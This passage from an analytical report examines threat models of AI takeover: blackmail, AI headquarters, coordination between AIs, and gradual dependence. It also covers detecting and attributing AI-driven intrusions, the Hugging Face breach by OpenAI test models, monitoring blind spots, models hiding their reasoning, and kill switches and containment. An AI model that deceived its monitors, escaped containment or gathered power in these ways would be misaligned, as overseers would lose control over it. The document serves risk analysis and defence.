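Most inventions need more than a good design. The 2036 critic points out that someone has to build prototypes, find components, test the product, get regulators' approval and sell it. New medicines have usually taken 10 to 15 years to reach patients, and new energy technologies have taken decades. Software is much quicker because it needs almost no manufacturing beyond copying. An AI could greatly speed up the research but might still have to wait for a clinical trial. Meanwhile, it could raise money from investors on the strength of its designs, but they would presumably want to know whom they were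 funding.

An AI can also use information to blackmail particular people. Karnofsky suggests that threats might win the cooperation of political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. Their cooperation could be very valuable because each of them can give orders to thousands of others. But blackmail works only while the victim fears exposure more than obedience. A victim who confesses, resigns or goes to the police is no longer useful, and may reveal what the AI wanted.

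### Who would keep the machines running?

An AI depends on people to keep its computers running, even when nobody is trying to stop it. Chips fail, cooling systems leak and power stations need fuel. OpenAI's computers alone drew up to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, about as much as 1.5 million American homes use. Supplying that electricity takes thousands of people who don't develop AI software.

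This makes killing or disabling everyone an odd first move. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, one reader argued that after a disaster, an AI would need enough robots to run something like the economy of a small city. The robots would have to drive trucks, operate power stations and build more robots, and the reader guessed that this would take many thousands of them, perhaps a million. Another reader replied that the AI could live off what people left behind. If it took 30 years to learn to make its own chips, it could use existing ones until then, and it could salvage scrap metal instead of opening mines. Neither reader had tested these guesses. Which guess is closer matters a great deal, because an AI that needs a city's worth of robots has to get people to build them first.

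Karnofsky expects that the AIs would first look for one or more "AI headquarters" rather than try to get rid of everyone. These would be properties safe from shutdown, where the AIs could run servers, do research and eventually build military equipment. Human allies could own them on paper. Over time, a headquarters might become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. People might know that the AIs there were gathering resources and still disagree about how serious the threat was.

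The comparison with small countries helps his case less than it seems to. Small countries have citizens who will defend them, treaties with larger ones, and neighbours who would object to an invasion. A building full of servers would have none of these unless some government chose to protect it. The 2036 critic thinks a government might well do so because it feared a rival country, without any persuasion from the AI. The government would build secure sites for its own AI research, with their own power supplies and protection against missiles. If the AI inside later turned against its owners, those defences would protect it from them.

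Depending on others doesn't rule out having power over them. Kings depended on farmers for food, but stayed in power because soldiers, officials and custom kept the farmers working. An AI could likewise depend on people to maintain its machines, as long as enough of them kept doing so out of fear, habit or a need for wages. It would also depend on people less as companies built more robots and connected them to AI systems. The need for electricity and repairs is therefore a serious obstacle to an AI trying to do without people soon, but much less of one to an AI that relies on people to work for it.

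### Would other AIs help or resist?

Karnofsky answers most of these objections by assuming that AIs would act together. If they didn't, the defenders would have more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI hardware at the end of 2025. If a rogue system took over every machine OpenAI used, others would still have six to nine times as much hardware. Much of that hardware was used to choose advertisements and videos, so it couldn't all have joined the defence at short notice. The defenders' share may also shrink. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, two leading companies that start with 20 per cent and grow a third faster than the world total would have about 80 per cent within five years.

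Many more AI agents are also active online than a year or two ago. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) compares this growth to the burst of new animal species in the Cambrian period. The agents work for different owners and do different jobs, so a rogue AI might equally find allies among them or systems whose job was to report it.

To cooperate, AIs would need to trust each other as well as communicate. Karnofsky mentions that they could open email accounts and write to each other. A critic asked what would stop a human investigator from opening an account too, pretending to be an AI and asking about the plan. AIs that could inspect each other's inner workings would be harder to fool, but the critic argued that the same tools would let their owners inspect them. Karnofsky replied that nobody should take good oversight for granted. He is right, but nobody should take trust between AIs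 for granted either. Copies of one model are more likely to conspire than models from rival companies, because they at least start with the same training and probably the same goals.

A slow attempt gives rivals time to appear, so an AI that expects it could be overtaken might act before it is ready. A rushed attempt is more likely to fail but could still do a lot of damage. Governments could be rushed too. The 2036 critic worries that a country about to lose the race might attack its rival's data centres or rush out its own AI with hardly any safety work.

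### Sudden takeover or gradual dependence

An AI attempting a sudden takeover would face nearly all of these obstacles at once. It would have to get money it can spend, find machines, recruit people, win over or beat other AIs, and secure its electricity before anyone organises a response. Karnofsky thinks even one AI might manage this in a world that had built few of them, because much of the world's computing power would still be available to whichever AI started copying itself first. He calls such a world "dry tinder", a phrase he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman. That description fits the present less well because many customers now compete for AI chips.

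In the other version, people supply most of what the AIs need. Karnofsky expects companies to create enormous numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and to use them in business decisions, vehicles, robots and perhaps weapons. The AIs mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow. An AI in this position doesn't need legal standing, because the company that runs it already has it. The AI has no wealth to hide, and others already pay the rent and employ the people who repair its machines.

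In return, people come to depend on the AI. A service becomes entrenched when stopping it would be worse for people than putting up with what it does. A hospital group, for example, might use an AI to schedule operations, order drugs and manage staff. In the first year, managers could go back to the old system within a week. Ten years later, the people who knew the old system might have retired, and switching off the AI could mean cancelling thousands of operations. Managers might well then accept decisions by the AI that they disliked.

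Dependence on AI has only just begun. Epoch AI reports that one in five American workers now gives tasks to AI instead of to other people. This measures use rather than dependence, since most of those workers could presumably still ask a colleague. But competition pushes people to depend on AI more. A hospital that insisted on human schedulers might lose its patients to a cheaper one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that those who don't put gaining power first are likely to lose influence to those who do, and that this could lead to catastrophe even if the AI has the goals its developers intended.

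It is less clear that the power would belong to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build very persuasive systems could influence public debates by choosing which positions their models argue for. Similarly, people's dependence on a scheduling or trading system gives power to its owner, as long as the owner can change what the system does. The AI gains power of its own only if it pursues something its owner doesn't want and the owner can't correct it or would lose too much by doing so.

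The gradual route therefore requires much less of the AI than the sudden one, but it depends much more on people, who would have to keep handing over responsibilities for years and stop checking the results. They would also have those years to change their minds. A bank that used AI systems from three suppliers and kept staff who could do the work by hand would give up some profit, but it could drop any one supplier.

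## Would anyone notice, and know that an AI was responsible?

Being able to drop a supplier helps a bank only if it knows something is wrong. After an attack over a network, people have to detect the intrusion, recognise that an AI carried it out, and learn whether a person directed the AI. Different parties usually hold the evidence for each of these. A company can watch its own machines, but if someone gave the AI instructions, the record of them is probably on somebody else's computer.

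A victim can often remove an intruder from its network without knowing whether the intruder is a person or an AI. But a company that mistakes a rogue AI for an ordinary criminal may repair its own network without warning anyone that a rogue AI is operating.

### How long intrusions go unnoticed

Google's security company Mandiant investigates break-ins for the victims and records the dwell time, which is how long an intruder was inside a network before anyone noticed. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers Mandiant's investigations during 2025, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intrusions with one espionage tool lasted 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep their activity records for only 90 days, so by the time they discover an intrusion that long, they may be unable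 to tell how the intruder got in or what it took.

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, thinks the median rose because intruders are getting more sophisticated. But the mix of cases also changed. Spies made up 16 per cent of the groups that Mandiant observed, twice their share in 2024, so the median could have risen even if no kind of intruder had become harder to catch.

Organisations in IBM's yearly survey took much longer, an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The law firm Alston & Bird says the survey covered 602 organisations that had an incident between March 2025 and February 2026.

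Much of the difference could come from the companies using different averages. IBM reports the mean, which a few very long cases can pull up, while Mandiant reports the median, or middle case. Five intrusions discovered after 2, 7, 14, 100 and 792 days would have a median of 14 days and a mean of 183, which would match both reports. The two companies also study different victims. Neither can count intrusions that nobody has found yet, so both figures are probably too low.

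Whether 14 days is fast enough depends on how long the takeover takes. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that might need about a week, in which case a typical victim would not notice until it was over. Karnofsky's AIs need much longer, because they have to rent hardware, recruit allies and build a headquarters. If half of all intrusions are discovered within 14 days, the chance that ten intrusions all stay hidden longer is about one in 1,000 (0.5 to the power of 10). This calculation favors the defenders by treating the intrusions as independent, since an intruder skilled enough to stay hidden in one network is likely to stay hidden in the next. On the other hand, the median comes from human intruders who mostly needed to succeed only once.

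Victims discovered the intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases, up from 43 per cent in 2024. Somebody outside the organisation told them in 34 per cent, and the intruders announced themselves in the other 14 per cent. In ransomware cases, where attackers lock a victim's computers and demand payment, the intruders announced themselves 44 per cent of the time, because victims can't pay a ransom they don't know about.

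The purpose of an attack affects how soon people notice it. Extortion and disruption are obvious almost at once. A theft leaves a balance that is too low, but somebody has to check it, and Ronin's operators took six days to notice. Copying information leaves the original in place, so an AI that wanted to learn a bank's plans would leave less for the bank to notice than one that wanted its money. Human spies have kept up this kind of intrusion for months.

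### Recognising an AI

Security staff see individual actions, such as someone logging in or opening a file. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control, draws on interviews with specialists and reports that these actions look almost the same whether an AI is acting by itself or a person is directing it. One interviewee was puzzled that AI models get nearly perfect scores on hacking tests while security teams aren't overwhelmed with AI attacks. There may be few such attacks, or there may be more than anyone thinks, with security teams recording them as the work of people.

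A formula from probability theory shows how much an investigator can learn from such traces. The odds that an AI acted alone are the chance that it did divided by the chance that it didn't. Each new piece of evidence changes them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if an AI acted alone ÷ chance of the evidence if a person was in charge)

An investigator learns nothing from an action that is equally likely whether or not an AI was acting alone. But small differences add up. If each of 500 actions were only 1 per cent more likely from an AI acting alone, together they would multiply the odds that one was responsible by about 145 (1.01 to the power of 500). Real actions depend on each other, so the gain would be smaller, but a whole campaign can still be recognisable even if no single step is.

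The specialists did expect differences on this larger scale. One said that human attackers normally work with others, for instance by buying passwords or sharing equipment. Another had seen an AI try to submit made-up research to a public software project, which no sensible human attacker would bother to do. This specialist suspected that the first rogue AIs would behave strangely, unlike the efficient planners in most scenarios. Strange behavior would help investigators, but one incident is weak evidence for this prediction, and more capable systems may behave less strangely.

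Investigators have already recognised AI in real attacks. In November 2026 Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which AI carried out the entire intrusion by itself. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the tools were fast but left plenty of traces. The targets appeared to be French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google inferred from Russian comments in the code that Russian speakers were behind the attack, but it didn't name a group or a government.

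The word "first" needs some care because people built this system and started it, which makes this a case of misuse, however little they did afterwards. Russian comments in a program show only that its users read Russian, as many people outside Russia do. Google detected the operation, recognised the AI and knew that people were behind it, but could not say who they were or whether they worked for anyone.

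Nobody has a reliable count of AI-driven attacks. They made up a quarter of the malicious attacks in IBM's survey, according to Alston & Bird, while Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Both can be true if IBM's figure includes attacks in which AI only helped, for example by writing a convincing email. But victims can report that an attack was AI-driven only if someone worked that out, and a survey can't correct for victims who got it wrong.

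Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues expect a gap to open between how well defenders can detect AI agents and how well they can detect traditional attacks (*Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*). Egan and Nie want the United States to set up new ways to detect, investigate and learn from AI-driven attacks (*Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening*, 2026). They begin with the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, which Anthropic found in its own records. Victims don't have such records, so they have to infer an AI's involvement from what the intruder left behind.

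### Was anyone directing it?

Even the owner of an AI agent may not know exactly what it is doing. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened to the public in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, report that only 17,000 people were behind them, with nearly 90 agents each on average. Hardly anyone could follow what that many agents were doing all day. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that when a few people have so many machines acting for them, it becomes much harder to trace who wrote something and who should answer for it.

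American banks already have this difficulty. In October 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that major banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts without the banks' approval. In most cases the customer had authorised the agent and given it a username and password to get help with their finances. Most banks forbid this and require people to log in themselves. But some agents phoned call centres or seemed to do things their users had not asked for. One bank executive said it was hard to distinguish an agent authorised by a customer from a rogue agent that had got into the account by itself.

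A bank can't tell from its own records whether an AI agent is doing what a customer wanted, because it never sees the customer's instructions. Suppose a customer tells an agent to "sort out my savings" and the agent tries to move everything to another bank. The bank sees a valid login and a transfer request, but the customer may not have wanted the money moved. The simplest way to find out is to ask the customer, which works well for one large transfer but badly for thousands of small requests a day.

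Mills relied largely on unnamed sources and didn't report that any agent stole money. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although people familiar with the decision said it had begun to block outside agents. Both can be true, because a bank can reasonably object to agents that its own customers use, and an agent that misunderstands a request is very different from one that has escaped human control. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are also restricting agents. Most banks have allowed, or are moving towards allowing, read-only access, which gives them much less need to know what an agent was told.

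The best-documented case of an intrusion that nobody intended happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking ability got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring found the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system but said it didn't know which model was behind it. Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own and said its security team had also noticed unusual activity.

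Hugging Face detected the intrusion and recognised within days that an AI was responsible. Its co-founder Clement Delangue said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). But several laboratories fit that description, and Hugging Face couldn't tell from it whether an employee, a customer or nobody had wanted the attack. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion when OpenAI got in touch.

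It is encouraging that Hugging Face and OpenAI noticed the event independently and that OpenAI acknowledged responsibility. But it is a little worrying that, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the activity was attributed to OpenAI only when the two investigations connected, because nothing Hugging Face could see gave it a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask for help. The paper calls this an attribution gap. It arises because the evidence is split between the victim and the AI company, not because AI agents are naturally more anonymous than human attackers.

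The proposed remedy is a shared procedure in which a victim would send the company that runs an agent's model details of what the agent did, and the company would quickly find the session that produced it. Agents wouldn't have to reveal their owners all the time, which should make the idea easier for ordinary users to accept. The procedure would have helped Hugging Face, but it would do less in the case that matters most to the takeover argument, where an AI runs on machines its developer doesn't control and no company has a record to search.

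Whether a person directed the attack also affects who is legally liable. In August, Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) described the legal question as untested. Delangue wanted some way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to attacks, but said Hugging Face would not sue for now. CyberScoop has since reported that California is suing OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer, so a court may have to decide how much it matters that nobody ordered the hacking.

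### An exercise with a rogue AI

If they are wrong about who attacked them, a company may sue the wrong party and a government could start a war. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, used to examine how officials might handle such uncertainty. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, for about two hours each time.

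The players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Current or former government principals, meaning people at the top of their agencies, filled seven of the 50 places across the four runs. Government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the other 33. The groups differed a good deal. One consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 players.

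In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. By the second turn, set a week later, the government had confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knew their motives.

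During the first turn, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly so that the AI can't spread | Essential partner |

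The responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible. The United States could hardly send forces towards Taiwan while asking China to cooperate closely on its computer networks. If the government wrongly blamed China, it would lose the partner it most needed and give the AI more time. If it blamed an AI when China was responsible, it would be sharing information about its defences with the country attacking it.

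Waiting for certainty also has risks. The players feared further attacks, and said that doubt about what might come next would push them towards more aggressive measures. They therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also asked for ways to find out quickly who owned an AI agent and whether an attack was an accident, and for a communication channel with China to be set up before a crisis. In the second turn, they wanted emergency shutdown plans that the government did not have.

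The exercise is good evidence of what information officials would ask for, but much weaker evidence of what they would do. The players didn't have to live with what they decided in a two-hour meeting, and they weren't bound by the views of anyone who has held the posts. They all advised the American side, so the exercise didn't test how Chinese officials would respond to a request for help. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and four small groups are too few for reliable comparisons.

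More importantly, RAND wrote the attack, so the exercise can't show that an AI could do what the agents in the story did, or how likely that is. The players also didn't have to work out who was responsible, because the organisers told them at the start of the second turn. Smith and colleagues call the results "an initial view" and plan further runs. In some of these, players may be able to analyse the attack and identify its source quickly. This would be useful because it would show whether better attribution leads to better decisions or only makes people surer of decisions they had already reached.

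The exercise gave its players an answer after a week, which looks reasonable now. About nine months after Smith and colleagues published their results in October 2025, Hugging Face suffered an intrusion whose source became public after five days. But OpenAI could check its own records and was willing to publish the answer. In the exercise, the government was trying to identify agents that nobody controlled, while the attack continued and several countries had reasons to lie.

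### What the monitoring of payments adds

Stopping a payment takes far less knowledge than responding to an attack by a state. The banks that refused or returned most of the Bangladesh payments didn't need to know whether a Korean programmer, a Russian gang or an AI had requested them.

People also watch payments much more closely than most of what happens on a computer network. A bank transfer leaves a record at both ends, and the two records have to agree. Customers read their statements and complain about payments they don't recognize. The law requires banks to look for suspicious activity, and on most blockchains anyone can follow stolen money from one address to the next. The typical detection times of two weeks or six months come from intrusions of every kind, so they probably overstate how long a large theft from a bank would go unnoticed. Bybit and Binance both knew about the thefts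 from them within about a day.

Mills's article is evidence of this vigilance. Banks noticed the agents even though most had a correct password and a customer's permission, and no money was missing. These were mainly ordinary commercial assistants, so banks might not do as well against a rogue AI. But a customer's bank account is one of the few places online where somebody is already checking whether the user is a machine.

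Heavy monitoring produces many false alarms. Suppose a bank handles ten million payments a day, 100 of which are thefts. Its software correctly flags 99 per cent of the thefts and wrongly flags one honest payment in 1,000. Staff would then receive about 10,100 alerts, of which only 99, or roughly one in 100, would be real. Holding every flagged payment would delay about 10,000 honest ones and anger customers, while letting payments through during the investigation would allow some of the 99 thefts to succeed. AI can help to sort the alerts, as it did at Hugging Face, but the bank would then rely on that AI to choose which alerts staff see.

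Noticing also helps less when money moves quickly. Noticing within a day was far too late to keep the money inside Binance, though it would help more with ordinary bank transfers.

Bank monitoring makes the second premise of the takeover argument harder to satisfy, at least if the AI needs to steal money from banks. It affects the third premise much less, because banks look for theft, fraud and money laundering. A company can give an AI more authority over its staff, or people can start taking an AI's advice on everything, without any of those crimes taking place. If anyone noticed an AI gaining power this way, it would probably be the people working alongside it, and they would have to recognise the problem in something they found useful.

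## Could it be contained or switched off?

Spotting a rogue AI only helps if people can then stop it. The claim that nobody could switch it off can mean several things. Stopping it might be physically impossible. It might be possible but take longer than the AI needs to finish what it is doing, or cost more than anyone will pay. Or the people who run the machines might act only on an order that nobody has the legal authority to give. These obstacles need different remedies. Governments can settle who has authority before an emergency, and people can get faster with practice, but neither helps if stopping the AI is physically impossible.

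Whether the AI could be contained or switched off depends a lot on how many machines it is running on and who owns them. The times in this table are rough guesses, counted from when somebody notices the problem.

| What is running | Who could stop it | How fast | Cost | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | The user, or the company running the AI | Seconds to an hour | Unfinished work | Which task it is, and what else the AI has access to |
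| One company's service | The company | Hours | Customers lose the service | Which models are affected, and where they run |
| Copies on machines owned by others | Each owner, perhaps under a court order | Days or longer | Other users of the same machines lose them too | Where every copy is |
| A system spread worldwide | Many companies and governments together | Nobody knows | Severe disruption to ordinary life | Where the copies are, and whether any are left |

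Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) set out what someone would need to know before ordering an emergency shutdown of an AI: where the problem is coming from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that method and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Engineers can answer these questions in advance for a refinery because it stays in one place, but an AI may be running in several places at once and, in the worrying cases, can move.

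### One running task

A single agent doing a single job is the easiest to stop. The user can end the session, and so can the company whose computers it runs on. This takes seconds, and only the unfinished work is lost.

But the agent may have left something behind, such as another program or an account that still works after the agent has gone. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report on shutting down AI by cutting its electricity, says there are signs from testing that agents have already acquired and used accounts and passwords their operators didn't know about. So whoever stops the agent also has to find out what it had access to.

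Software companies have begun to sell tools for shutting down AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's whole account, and then blocks the passwords the agent was using. The company says the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of today's office assistants, but it is much harder to guarantee for the kind of AI that the takeover argument is about.

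AI developers need similar controls for their own experiments. After its models got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and introduced new rules, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Monitoring software must now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test, so a detected problem should last no more than about an hour.

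Pausing an AI after an hour would be soon enough to prevent some harms but not others. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through the Zero Energy network took five hours, so a pause after one hour would have interrupted every run. But it would have been too late for most of the money stolen from Binance, which left in about 20 minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would remove the wait for staff, but they would also stop legitimate work whenever the software mistook it for a severe issue.

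The hour begins only when the software detects something, and detection is the weaker part of the arrangement. OpenAI says that its present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the company overhauled the system after that intrusion, so this is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. During the actual incident in July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the 17th as a customer worried about its own data, and found out only on the 20th that its own agents were responsible, according to a later article by Fortune (2026).

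Anthropic's monitoring also had large gaps, at least when the company wrote its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. According to Axios, Anthropic gave the monitoring system ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. The system missed 20 of them on every try and caught only eight on every try. If it had had an even chance of catching each attack on each try, it would have caught 99.9 per cent of them at least once (1 − 0.5¹⁰). So the system had blind spots, and an AI that found one could have kept using it. METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

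OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this writing doesn't always reflect what the model is trying to do. If it hides the model's aims, the people monitoring it may not know that they need to shut it down, even if a shutdown takes only a second. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

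### One company's service

A popular AI service runs many copies of the same model. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so shutting down one data centre would not turn either off. This is only a small obstacle for the company running the service, because it put the copies there and controls which requests reach them.

In June 2026, the US government unintentionally tested how fast a company could withdraw a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's two newest models. Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreigners at such short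 notice, so it cut off every customer.

Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute to see when it would stop answering. The first failure came at 9:59 p.m., about four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Other customers may have lost access a little earlier or later.

On 26 June the government made exceptions that let a set of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an account of the order by the law firm Mayer Brown. Fable 5 was available again around the world by 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

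A cooperative developer can therefore withdraw a model in one evening, even if it thinks the order is wrong. Anthropic complied while objecting that the government had shown it evidence of only a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that this was a poor reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

The withdrawal was also less disruptive than many shutdowns would be. Anthropic's other models kept working, and the error message Willison received listed one of them as a replacement. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were new, so customers had not had years to build their work around them. If a company had to withdraw all its models after hospitals and banks had come to depend on them, its managers and the government would probably hesitate much longer.

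### Who has the authority?

The Commerce Department issued the June order under a law that mainly lets it control exports with both civilian and military uses. Mayer Brown calls the step unprecedented. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in three published opinions it had said that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

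Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends private letters of this kind to companies that sell computer chips, but had never sent one covering every foreigner in the world. No other part of the government formally reviewed the order first. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told Congress that no such review was required. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein concludes that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules about when to use it.

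So doubtful authority did not slow this shutdown, though it might have if Anthropic had refused and asked a court to suspend the order. Politicians have since proposed clearer powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would let federal officials order a company to disable a model that they judge capable of catastrophic harm, and California's governor issued an order in September to advance the creation of a kill switch. The British government has rejected calls for one, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). Lawmakers have left it unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when they would be justified in using it, as Frazier (2026) complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*.

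The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes any compulsory switch. The danger is real, because many hospitals and banks may one day use the same model, and a criminal or a rogue AI that got control of the switch could threaten to turn the model off for all of them. But a company that runs an AI service can already turn it off, as Anthropic did. A law that only said who may order the company to do so would add much less danger than one that required new shutdown machinery inside every model.

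### Why the June withdrawal says little about a rogue AI

The June case involved no loss of control. Officials were worried about misuse, the models did nothing to resist, and Anthropic knew where they were running. A rogue AI might have copied itself elsewhere or misled its developer about what it was doing. Even without doing either, it could have done a lot of damage in four and a half hours.

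The order was also about who could use the models, and a developer can withdraw a model from customers while still running it for its own staff. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was making heavy internal use of Mythos 5 and a stronger, unreleased model for programming, producing data and as agents. Loss of control may well begin with models used internally, since a developer's newest models are usually its most capable and may work on the developer's own systems. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face intrusion.

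*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that the strongest unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people checking it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

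The sources are anonymous, and "difficult to contain" could mean anything from cheating on a test to getting out onto the internet. The phrase doesn't imply that the companies are unable to turn these models off. As far as anyone outside knows, both could stop running them tonight. The main obstacle at present is that they would lose the models' work, and each would worry that the other would carry on. The problem would be worse if a model deceived its developers so well that they saw no reason to stop it. One researcher quoted by Mills expects this to happen once models are smarter than people.

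In their replies, neither company disputed what the sources said about the tests. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to allow more time for security.

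OpenAI also says that it now isolates GPT-6 Astra and similar models more strictly, encrypts saved copies of them, monitors everything they do, and requires each model to pass a safety evaluation before employees can use it. Encryption is probably the most useful of these measures against an escape, because a stolen copy won't run without the key. It doesn't protect against a model that misbehaves on the machines where OpenAI runs it.

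### Copies on other people's machines

A developer can't shut down copies of its model on machines it doesn't control. Someone may have stolen the model or downloaded it because its weights are open, or a customer may have a licence to run it privately.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because each of them has a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer. The developer can remove the model from its website, change the licence or release a safer version, but none of this affects the copies people already have. If a government ordered those copies deleted, law-abiding companies might comply, but other people could ignore the order, and anyone with a surviving copy could make unlimited new ones.

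Stopping a rogue AI is a different task from recalling the model it was built from, though. A downloaded file does nothing until a person or program loads it onto a suitable computer. To stop a rogue AI, people have to find the computers where it is running, and there will be far fewer of those than downloaded files.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been warning American policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Both companies would gain if governments restricted their competitors, and supporters of open models argue that competition and research depend on broad access. The companies are right that a published model can't be recalled, but that doesn't settle whether publishing one is worth the risk.

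### Why large models are harder to hide

Strong models need a lot of hardware, which helps anyone trying to stop them. To answer at a useful speed, a model generally has to keep its parameters in the memory of the machines running it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold less than 2 per cent of that. Someone could divide the model among 60 or so laptops in different homes, but the laptops would have to pass results back and forth for every word, so the model would run very slowly. A strong rogue AI would probably need specialised servers, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and usually belong to a company that charges for their use.

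Most of these servers are in known places. Five large technology companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, so they could search many of the likely hiding places by checking their own machines. The rest belongs to many owners in many countries. Governments could also keep better records of where advanced chips go.

But Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A rogue AI could therefore run in many more places than a company could have trained it, and those places are smaller and easier to overlook. One copy might hide among the ordinary customers of a mid-sized data centre, but a million copies could hardly do so, because they would use a noticeable share of the world's AI hardware and somebody would have to pay for it. So the need for hardware makes it difficult for an AI to grow into Karnofsky's huge population of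 copies, but is much less of an obstacle to its survival.

A model's need for large hardware will help defenders less over time. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling at anything like the recent rate, an office computer could within a few years run a model as capable as one that needs a server room today. Defenders would also have better AI by then, but they would have many more machines to search.

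In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed making AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation, which the authorities could let expire. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but that the think tank says they need to be harder to get around. Countries with access to AI chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all the most advanced ones. Chips already in use would presumably keep working without it, so the full benefit would come only once owners replaced them.

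### Cutting the power

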